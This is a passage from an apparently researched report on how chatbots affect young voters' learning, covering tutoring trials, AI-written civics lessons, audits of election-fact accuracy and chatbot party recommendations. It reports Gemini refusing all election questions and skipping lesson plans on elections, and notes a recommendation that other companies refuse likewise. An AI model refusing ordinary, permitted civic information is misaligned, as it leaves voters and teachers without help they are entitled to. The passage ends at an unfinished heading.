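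The experiment used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes in school maths, which should help pupils who read the explanations. But these models also produce finished answers more reliably, so copying is at least as tempting as it was.

More recent research suggests that the problem persists. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learnt from them. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so they had to infer its effect by comparing problems that AI could solve easily with those it found harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. One of them told FutureEd, an American education think tank, that this "cognitive surrender" might also be happening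 in writing and science.

The same paper describes three experiments by other researchers. In these, AI help improved people's maths and reading while they had it, but left them less persistent and less successful when they then worked alone. Being less persistent could matter for a new voter, because comparing manifestos is slow and often dull.

### How students use the chatbot

Access to an ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. Some students could use AI, and most of them used the provided ChatGPT account, which ran on GPT-4o. The others could use only ordinary websites and the reading material.

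On a test straight afterwards, with no help allowed, students who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference just short of statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. More students in the AI group cheated on the first test, but nobody in either group cheated a week later.

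The results may differ from those in Turkey because of how the students used the chatbot. Judging by their conversation records, 61% of those who used ChatGPT mainly had it explain things or otherwise worked alongside it, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, a large difference. A week later, when everyone wrote a new essay unaided, that advantage was gone.

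This last comparison is weak, because 9% of the users is only about half a dozen people, and they chose to work that way. Six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes discuss provide better evidence. In these, researchers steered some learners towards working with the AI rather than copying from it, and four of the six found that this raised test scores. In one, described in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), secondary pupils prepared for a reading test held three days later. Pupils who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only asked the chatbot questions.

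Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier experiments and found a modest average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI. Many of these experiments used chatbots that researchers had restricted or adapted for teaching. Contractor and Reyes's own experiment gave everyone the same amount of time, whereas a pupil at home can let the chatbot finish the homework in ten minutes and then stop. They cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as pupils without AI did just as well in exams.

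Students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their own scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was nearly right.

### A trial that taught income tax

The school trial closest to politics was about teaching Belgian income tax. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, assigned 2,440 Flemish pupils, mostly aged 16 to 18, to one of three ways of studying it between January and May 2025. The control group used existing course materials. The second group had shorter lessons and a generic chatbot that covered the general principles of taxation but not the details of Belgian law. The third group had a chatbot that was tailored to the Flemish curriculum and the Belgian tax code and adapted to each pupil's answers.

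The tailored chatbot raised the share of pupils who completed the module by 9.7 percentage points, and the generic one lowered it by 5.0 points. About 24% of the control group finished, so roughly two thirds of pupils did not finish even with the tailored chatbot. The trial can't separate the effect of having information about Belgian law from the effect of adapting to the pupil.

It shows much less about learning, because about three quarters of the pupils never took the final test. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte assumed that all of these pupils had learnt nothing, and estimated that the tailored chatbot raised scores by 0.036 standard deviations (their abstract gives 0.06). This may not be a conservative estimate, although they call it one, because more of the tailored group took the test. That group would come out ahead even if everyone who finished had learnt the same amount, whichever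 materials they used. A more careful method that allows for the dropouts gives an effect between 0.01 and 0.11, which is positive but small.

The paper also reports that pupils who completed the tailored module because they were offered it remembered much more two months later (0.36 standard deviations). This figure comes from only 141 pupils still taking part. Across everyone in the trial, there was no reliable sign of a lasting gain.

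The result for the generic chatbot is worrying if teenagers are to study politics by themselves with a general tool. A pupil who asks about rent controls and gets the general theory but not the local law may well lose interest too. The comparison is not exact, because this chatbot apparently could not look up Belgian tax rates, as many now can.

### Tutors designed by teachers and companies

University students learnt more with AI tools designed by their own teachers. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in applied courses such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Teachers built practice tutors, simulations, role-plays and coaches that asked students questions, and most required students to attempt a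 problem before getting the answer.

Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the analysis, though the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice that. Teachers who had to wait also wrote plans and received training, so the gain is less likely to be due to extra enthusiasm among teachers who did not have to wait. Each class had its own mix of tools, so nobody can tell which ones worked.

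A British trial of an AI tutor called Medly found a similar gain among pupils revising for their GCSE science exams, which most pupils take at 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils offered Medly scored 13.95 marks on average, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 31% did not take the second, and more of those who missed it were in the comparison group, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

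Companies now offer something similar to everyone. ChatGPT has a "study mode" and Google's Gemini has "guided learning", both of which ask questions and explain step by step instead of giving the whole answer. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated these modes in live classrooms. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing study mode* that its version, which works through written instructions to the model, would sometimes behave inconsistently and make mistakes.

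OpenAI has since tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used Google and YouTube without AI summaries. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. These are early results from the company that sells the product. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that study mode is better than that.

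A larger study under way in Estonia involves nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 and will run for several months. It should provide more evidence about teenagers. They can leave study mode at any time and ask for the answer.

### Civics lessons written by chatbots

Many pupils will learn civics from AI-written material without using a chatbot themselves, because their teachers use one to plan lessons. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for lessons on each of the 53 topics in the Massachusetts civics curriculum for eighth grade, when pupils are about 13 or 14. The chatbots produced 310 lesson plans (311 according to their conference summary, *Hype, Help, or Harm?*) containing 2,230 activities.

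About 90% of the activities involved lower-order thinking, in which pupils remember, understand or apply information. ChatGPT's lesson on elections, for instance, began with a question about what pupils already knew and went on to a slide presentation. Only 10% of the activities required pupils to analyse, evaluate or create something.

The 90% figure makes the lessons sound duller than some of them were. Trust and colleagues counted role-plays, mock protests and debates as "applying" when the teacher assigned the roles and supplied the material, and many civics teachers would be glad to see more of those. The study also didn't compare the lessons with ones written by teachers. Still, 45% of the activities only required pupils to recall or listen to information, which is a lot for a subject that is supposed to prepare people to make decisions.

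The researchers used short requests such as "Write a lesson plan for..." and did not ask for improvements. That was probably realistic, since only two of the ten history teachers they consulted said they would send a follow-up. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. The researchers classified 85% of Gemini's optional extension tasks as requiring higher-order thinking, compared with 9% of its class activities.

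The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably write better plans. At the time, Gemini produced no plans for seven topics, including elections and political protest, because Google had restricted its answers on elections. A teacher relying on it would have had to plan some of the most political lessons without its help.

In Education Week (2025), Trust and Maloy advised teachers to write their own plan and then ask a chatbot for ideas, such as ten ways to teach a particular rebellion. The civics charity iCivics instead offers a tool that finds lessons it has already vetted and writes no new ones. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study reported by FutureEd, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at private schools in Turkey in 2025. Alp Sungu, who ran the experiment with colleagues, suspects teachers were using AI to replace their own work instead of improving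 it, and said the results were not good enough.

### Chatbots that challenge the user

A tutor that gives hints needs to know what answer they should lead to. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's LearnLM in British classrooms, the researchers gave the model each question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake behind it. That could work for "What does a rent cap do?" but not for "Should there be a rent cap?", which has no agreed answer. A chatbot can still help with such a question by making the pupil defend an opinion.

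Debate Guru, an AI debate tutor, generates arguments and rebuttals for pupils to answer and gives feedback on their speeches. Nadan, Goldberg and colleagues (*Debate Guru*, 2026) tried it with about 50 pupils in grades 8 to 11 at two American summer schools. One class used it alongside a Chekhov story about capital punishment, and the other took a two-week course of ten debating lessons.

Pupils rated their own confidence and skills on a seven-point scale before and after. The average rating rose by 1.3 points in the literature class and 2.1 in the debating class. These are big increases, but they are weak evidence that the software helped. The study had no control group, and pupils who spend two weeks learning to debate would probably feel better at it without any AI. Nobody tested whether their arguments had improved. Some survey questions also asked whether AI was helpful, and two of the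 paper's four writers work for the company that makes the product.

CivicChats, from a team at the University of Chicago, is designed for voters rather than schools and covers measures on American ballots. The university's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes its three modes. If a voter supports a rent control measure, the question-and-answer mode explains what the measure would do and the main considerations on each side. The argumentative mode gives strong arguments against it. The reflective mode asks which values lie behind the voter's support and what would change their mind. Users can record their position as yes, no or undecided and update it as they go.

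The team built CivicChats partly because ordinary chatbots are prone to sycophancy. It also built CivicEval, which grades conversations on whether the chatbot was even-handed and challenged the user enough. A chatbot could get a perfect score on CivicEval without its users learning anything. To test whether users learn, the team is comparing the three modes with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot, assessing how well people understand a measure and how well they justify their position. It has not yet reported any results.

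The argumentative mode poses a risk for someone new to politics. Unlike an experienced voter, a 17-year-old who hears only the case against rent control may not already know the case for it, and could be persuaded by whichever side the chatbot happens to argue.

### What classmates and a teacher add

In a class discussion, pupils hear from people who actually hold different views. One pupil's family may have just had a rent increase, while another's may let out a flat. Each can raise points the others would not have thought to ask a chatbot about. Pupils also have to answer objections they did not ask for, and a teacher can notice when half the class has misunderstood something.

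A chatbot can produce arguments for several sides, but some evidence suggests it is a poor substitute for a group of people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) evaluates the quality of models' discussion and reasoning and the diversity of their perspectives. It concludes that current general-purpose models can't reliably reason through questions on which people's values differ. However, the study did not test models told to play particular people, or discussions that included both people and AI, and either might do better.

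*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a trial in which undergraduate physics students learnt more, at least in the short term, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from classes built around active participation. But physics students are all working towards the same answer, so they lose less by working alone than students learning about politics do. When students discuss rent control, for example, the disagreement is a large part of what there is to learn.

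Privacy also has advantages. A pupil who is embarrassed not to know what a constituency is can ask a chatbot without anyone hearing. Nadan and colleagues suggest that practising against software helps quieter pupils, who often get left out of fast debates. Ideally, these pupils would then use their arguments in class. But chatbots could replace contact with people, as some teachers in Li and colleagues' trial noticed. One said that fewer students emailed about practical matters or came to office hours.

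None of the trials described here compares a private chat with a class discussion of the same political question. For some pupils, a chatbot would not replace a class discussion anyway, because their teachers believe that discussing parties is not allowed at all.

### Teaching students to check the answers

Pupils can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but to check what a chatbot says about a party's housing policy, they have to find another source, decide whether to trust it and notice what is missing from the chatbot's answer. These skills belong in media literacy teaching, which covers how to judge information and where it comes from.

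*CIVIC Five Pillars for Using Artificial Intelligence in Social Studies Education*, a framework for teachers, makes the critical evaluation of AI-generated content one of its five principles, but it does not test whether the teaching works. In the Debate Guru classes, pupils looked for logical gaps and hidden ethical assumptions in arguments the software had written. The exercise is promising, but the survey did not measure whether pupils got better at finding them. Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms*, note that few studies have looked at how students judge the accuracy of chatbot answers.

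Simple written advice on how to study with a chatbot had mixed results in two experiments cited by Contractor and Reyes. In one, the advice raised later test scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam. Changing a habit seems easier than improving what people learn. Neither experiment shows that students became better at spotting false claims.

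A direct test would give some classes a lesson on checking chatbot answers and others their usual lesson. Some weeks later, all the pupils would read chatbot answers about the parties' policies and have time to look things up. A few answers would include an invented pledge or leave out a party, but most would have to be accurate. Otherwise, pupils who had learnt to distrust everything would get top marks, though they would be no better prepared to vote than pupils who believed everything.

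## How often chatbots get election and news facts wrong

Chatbots now get most simple voting questions right, but they make many more mistakes when a rule has changed recently or differs from place to place. The evidence comes from audits, which have no participants, so the results aren't specific to young people. But the audits include many questions that first-time voters need to ask, such as how to register, when to vote and who is standing.

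### Voting rules

In January and February 2026, the States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries simple questions about voting, such as how to register in Arizona and when Michigan holds its primary. Its researchers checked the 402 answers against official state websites and found no factual errors (*AI and Elections*, 2026).

The result is weaker evidence of accuracy for Google than for ChatGPT, which wrote full answers and made no errors. Partway through the test, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains hardly any claims that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers took this form.

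The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online manipulation, ran a harder test in June 2026. It asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). It chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then graded the answers against full reference answers.

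Of the 900 English answers, about 6% contained a wrong fact, 6% were out of date and 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once, so small gaps between chatbots may be due to chance.

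Models that cost less per question tended to give less complete answers. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes the Institute's conclusion that voters without subscriptions are more likely to get poor guidance. This would matter for teenagers, who may not be able to pay. But all six models were the free defaults, so the test did not compare free chatbots with paid ones.

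Another audit, done in October 2026, much closer to the November midterms, found a similar rate of wrong and outdated answers. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the results for NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude made such mistakes about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

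The think tank Demos found far more errors before the Scottish election of May 2026, in which 16-year-olds could vote. On 27 March it put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each of five services, according to Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*. About 34% of the answers contained factual errors. Local Government Lawyer lists some of them, including a wrong election date, a candidate who did not exist and an invented expenses scandal. One of the five services was Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would choose for election questions, so the average may slightly overstate the error rate of the others.

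### The news

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, tested them on a much wider range of subjects. It asked four chatbots 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and everyday matters, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. For questions about elections, the overall error rate was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

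Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI models, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is higher than ChatGPT's error rate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The exact percentages are uncertain, but ChatGPT made fewer mistakes than Claude in both American audits that included them, so the difference between them is probably real.

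Forum AI's best-known figure is that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. A single fault was enough for an answer to count, and faults included favouring one side or citing a poor source as well as getting facts wrong. The headline of Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, therefore misstates the figure as "wrong 90% of the time". *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-made voter guides that found basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". That is the highest rate in the review, so the average must be lower.

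Chatbots did better on precise questions about the day's events. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on six regional BBC services. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and about 12% of all 12,600 answers were wrong. Accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer options.

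### When the question contains a mistake

People who are new to politics often get a name or a detail wrong in their questions. The Stanford researchers imitated this by changing one detail in each question about the United States and Canada, such as who had said something. The four leading models they tested answered 88% to 96% of the original questions correctly. When the questions contained a false detail, Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 only 19%. Flagging the false detail didn't always lead to a correct answer, as Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of them but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

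Chatbots do much better with well-known falsehoods. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on disputed election claims, and the chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and supported it in only 1%. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a test based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the testers put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

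A likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot searching the web will find journalists' corrections of the famous claims, but not a correction of one student's confusion about which minister announced a rent freeze.

### Four kinds of fault

Chatbots sometimes give *wrong facts*, meaning claims that were never true. Meta's chatbot twice told the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that the midterms were on 4 November instead of 3 November. Several chatbots suggested that anyone may hand in another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states under some circumstances. Forum AI found that Gemini overstated the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums, giving 65% to 67% when the approved average was about 22%. Readers may have little reason to doubt such a precise figure.

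An *out-of-date fact* used to be true. In Arizona, election officials contact voters whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on file. Five of the six chatbots said these voters have five *business* days after the election to fix the problem, but the rule for 2026 is five *calendar* days. After an election on Tuesday 3 November, the deadline would be Sunday 8 November, but a voter who trusted one of these chatbots could wait until Tuesday 10 November and be two days late.

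Chatbots that search the web can still give outdated answers, because old pages stay online. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European and North American public broadcasters, found that Copilot had relied on a 2006 BBC article to describe a bird flu vaccine trial as under way. When Dutch broadcasters asked Copilot who the Pope was, it named Francis and added that he had died the previous month.

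An answer can have a *missing fact* even if every sentence in it is true. In the States United test, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A subtler example is postal voting in Utah, where voters must write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number at all, and 4 of those explained the signature check. Someone voting for the first time wouldn't know to ask about the rule.

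Omissions also explain most of the gap between languages. The share of answers that were accurate and complete was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

An *unsupported claim* is one that the cited page doesn't back up, though the claim may still be true. The broadcasters found significant sourcing problems, including missing or irrelevant links, in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and between 15% and 24% for the other three chatbots. Most users would run into these problems less often, because the chatbots in this test had an extra instruction they could fail to follow, which was to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible.

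States United cites a study commissioned by the New York Times in which 37% to 56% of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, made claims that their sources did not support. The study's questions were not about elections. The American election audits mostly sorted links by type of website, but a link to a government site can still lead to the wrong page.

### Why local rules and minor candidates are harder

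Chatbots have less information about local politics, as they do about small parties. A candidate for the state legislature may have only one web page. Yamil Velez, who helped develop the VAA Bot, told the New York Times that chatbots probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaigns have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Chatbots may give a shorter answer, or none, about a candidate who lacks the money or staff to do this.

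The Stanford researchers found that more than 70% of errors happened during search. In 39% of errors, the chatbot failed to find a relevant enough page, and in 33% it found a page on the same subject with different facts. When chatbots found the right page, they almost always answered correctly. One question was based on a BBC Hindi article that put India's share of the world's merchant seafarers at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Similarly, a voter who asks about a county's rules could easily get an answer based on a national guide.

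Local rules also change often and come with conditions. For instance, whether Ohio voters who have moved can still vote, and where, depends on when and where they moved. Seven of 12 answers to a question about this were wrong or out of date. Better models might fix that, because accuracy on Ohio questions ranged from 30% for the worst chatbot to 83% for the best. In Arizona, even the best chatbot was only 70% accurate, and de la Fuente and colleagues suggest that up-to-date information was hard to find. If so, the state could help by updating its web pages.

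Lists of candidates are also a problem because they keep changing until nominations close. At least nine people had declared for governor of Arizona when States United ran its test, and more could still join. Every written answer about that race was incomplete, compared with 44% of those about Pennsylvania's. ChatGPT's answers about governors linked to Wikipedia more than five times on average, and Wikipedia's volunteers may take days to add a new candidate.

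### What the error rates mean for one voter

Suppose an 18-year-old needs six facts to vote: the election date, how to register, the registration deadline, what identification to bring, where to vote and when the polls close. If a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is about 74% (0.95⁶), so roughly one such voter in four would get at least one wrong fact. At 99% accuracy, the chance that all six are right would be about 94%.

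The errors probably aren't independent. A chatbot that relies on a voter guide from 2024 may get the date, the deadline and the identification rule wrong together. In the most extreme case, 95% of voters would get six right facts and 5% would get six wrong ones. The average is 0.3 wrong facts per voter either way, but when errors cluster, fewer voters get wrong facts and those who do get more of them. The chance of getting everything right is therefore probably between 74% and 95%.

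In one of the October errors, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on those dates could miss the real deadline. A date that was a week too early would be less harmful, because the voter would just register early.

### Whether chatbots are getting more accurate

Error rates from different audits can't simply be lined up by date, because the questions and the grading differ so much.

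*Inconsistent and Unreliable* (Weinmann and Allen, 2025) describes the earliest of the main audits. In January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that promotes democracy, asked six chatbots 15 questions about the electoral process in both German and English. Gemini and Copilot refused to answer any of them. The other four gave 20 false or misleading answers out of 120, and the search chatbot Perplexity gave half of those 20. False answers were more than twice as common in German, the language most German voters would use, as in English.

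The broadcasters' study followed in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

| Source | Time of test | Questions | Answers with a wrong or out-of-date fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinmann and Allen | January 2025 | German electoral process | 17% of those answered |
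| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | News, in 14 languages | 20% (significant problems only) |
| States United | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | 7–8% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | Simple voting questions, three states | 0% |
| Stanford HAI | February 2026 | Same-day news, multiple choice | 12% |
| Local Government Lawyer (Demos) | March 2026 | Three Scottish constituencies | 34% |
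| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | News, politics and consumer questions | 30% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% |
| Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | How to vote in the midterms | 14% |

Repeated tests are a better guide, and two of them show improvement. In autumn 2025, States United found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. A few months later, it asked the same three questions and some new ones, and found no errors. The second round covered only three of the original six states, which may have made it easier, but ChatGPT's improvement is probably real.

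The BBC compared its part of the broadcasters' study with a test it had run in December 2024. Between the two tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. The first test mostly used paid versions of the chatbots and the second used free ones, which could have hidden some of the progress.

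Before the British general election of July 2024, ChatGPT answered 78% of 100 election questions correctly, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Velez said that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use a search engine instead, but that chatbots are becoming more accurate. Chatbots clearly seem to be improving on simple, well-documented questions. Nobody has yet published a repeated test of how they handle local rules and minor candidates. The charity Full Fact has started a continuing benchmark of chatbots, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and this may make such comparisons easier.

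### Why people can still learn from chatbots that make mistakes

Despite these error rates, the AI Security Institute found that people learnt about as much from chatbots as from search engines. Much of the explanation is that audits count flawed answers, while experiments measure what people believe afterwards. If each answer contains ten claims, and each claim independently has a 96.5% chance of being right, about 30% of answers will contain at least one error, which is the rate Forum AI found. Across all the answers, a reader would still see about 28 true claims for every false one.

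The studies also asked different kinds of questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue deliberately picked states where rules had changed, and Demos asked about individual constituencies. The learning experiments mostly tested a few claims about well-documented matters such as crime rates and climate change, so they didn't count errors about anything else. In the broadcasters' study, too, straightforward factual questions caused the fewest problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

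Both kinds of evidence can therefore be right, but they matter for different purposes. A student who wants to understand the argument over rent controls can still learn from an answer with one wrong figure, but correct facts about other things don't help a student who needs the registration deadline and gets the wrong date.

Most audits also have no comparison group, so they don't show whether young people would find fewer errors elsewhere. People make mistakes too. For example, Greenwood's article on the Institute's audit gives 55% as the share of Spanish answers that were inaccurate or incomplete, but 55% were accurate and complete.

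### What companies do about it

Google has often restricted its chatbot's answers. Gemini made no errors about the electoral process before the German election because it refused to answer, and Weinmann and Allen recommended that other companies do the same. They argue that a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. Some will, but an 18-year-old who was only half interested may give up.

The lists of links that Google introduced in February 2026 are a milder version of this. They contained between one and two links to state government sites on average, so voters could still reach official information, but they had to recognise which link to open. States United criticises the change because the earlier written summaries mentioned a state election website 55.6% of the time, while it scored the lists at zero. That comparison is too harsh because it ignores links to official sites unless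 the text recommends them. States United also reports that Google's chatbot gave commercial reasons for the change, but this is poor evidence of the company's motives because a chatbot can invent an explanation.

Other companies' chatbots answer the question and also refer voters to an official or non-partisan source. When users ask Claude about an election, it displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a service run by the non-profit Democracy Works. The banner is separate from the generated text, so it can be right when the answer is wrong, as Claude's answers often were in October. But a link helps only people who open it, and most people in Melumad and Yun's experiment with links did not open them. No audit has measured how many voters use the banner.

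Users may see little reason to check chatbots' answers. Almost half of British adults under 35 completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, compared with just over a third of all adults, according to separate BBC research cited in the broadcasters' study. When BBC Wales tested chatbots before the Senedd election, Microsoft told reporters that Copilot encouraged users to verify details themselves, according to BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*.

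Supplying accurate data to the chatbot would help even people who never click a link. Anchor Change, whose author sits on the board of Democracy Works, reports that OpenAI arranged for Democracy Works to provide ChatGPT with information on registration, deadlines and polling places from autumn 2026, and for the Associated Press to provide live vote counts on election night. The approach is promising but has not yet been well tested. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected chatbot answers in June, before the arrangement began, and mostly through software for developers, which may lack the safeguards in the public products. ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten in October suggests that the supplied data had not solved the problem by then, but there is no way to tell whether it helped without answers to the same questions from before the change.

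Chatbots are more likely to refer users to official sources when they can't answer a question themselves. When asked for the nearest polling station, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88% of its answers because it did not have the user's location, compared with 34% for other questions. Answers about candidates almost never linked directly to a state election site, where voters could find the full list of candidates.

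## Voting recommendations and political slant

Chatbots that recommend a party usually pick one on the user's side of politics, but they name a few parties far too often and others hardly at all. A chatbot that refuses to recommend one can still describe the parties' policies in a way that favours one of them.

### Two tests with invented voters

Eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the results of a chatbot test in *AP warns* (2025). It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the views of invented voters and compared the chatbots' advice with the results of two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The chatbots had to name the three parties that best matched each voter, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog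 warns* (2025).

The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives their shares as 30% and 25%. Four other parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when a voter's views exactly matched theirs.

An unbalanced set of voter profiles probably doesn't explain this. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the profiles represented centrist parties evenly. Reports of the test name eleven parties, so if each had the same number of matching profiles, any two together should have come first at most 18% of the time.

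Al Jazeera describes the chatbots as favouring the fringes, but they may instead favour prominent parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) point out in *Fact check* that the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two parties forecasters expected to win the most seats. Joost van der Burgt, the project's manager, told them that a chatbot may pick whichever party looks like a safe choice for a given end of the spectrum, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. Prominence can't be the whole explanation, because JA21, a fairly new party with less media coverage, came up surprisingly often. The CDA almost never did, even though The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that it was closing in on the PVV in the polls.

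The 56% is an average across four chatbots, one of which exceeded 80%. If all four advised the same number of voters, the other three averaged about 48%, which is still far too high. The size of the test is unclear because Al Jazeera reports 1,500 profiles in total, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 for each party, which would make at least 2,200.

A more basic criticism is that the test assumes the voting advice applications are right. StemWijzer and Kieskompas each use their own statements and matching rules, so they could disagree about a voter who falls between two parties. But that wouldn't explain why the chatbots hardly ever ranked the CDA first for voters who matched it exactly. The invented voters also had a full set of opinions, so the test can't show how good the advice would be for a 19-year-old who types two sentences about rent and student debt.

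The models favoured different parties in a Danish test in February and March 2026. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how a team created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a long-established liberal party.

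The same team also had the models fill in a candidate questionnaire themselves, and all of them came out in the centre or to the left of it. A model can therefore give centre-left answers and still recommend a party on the right to too many voters. The Danish researchers gave the models no background information, so the results reflect what the models learned in training. A chatbot that looked up the manifestos might do better.

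### How to score a match

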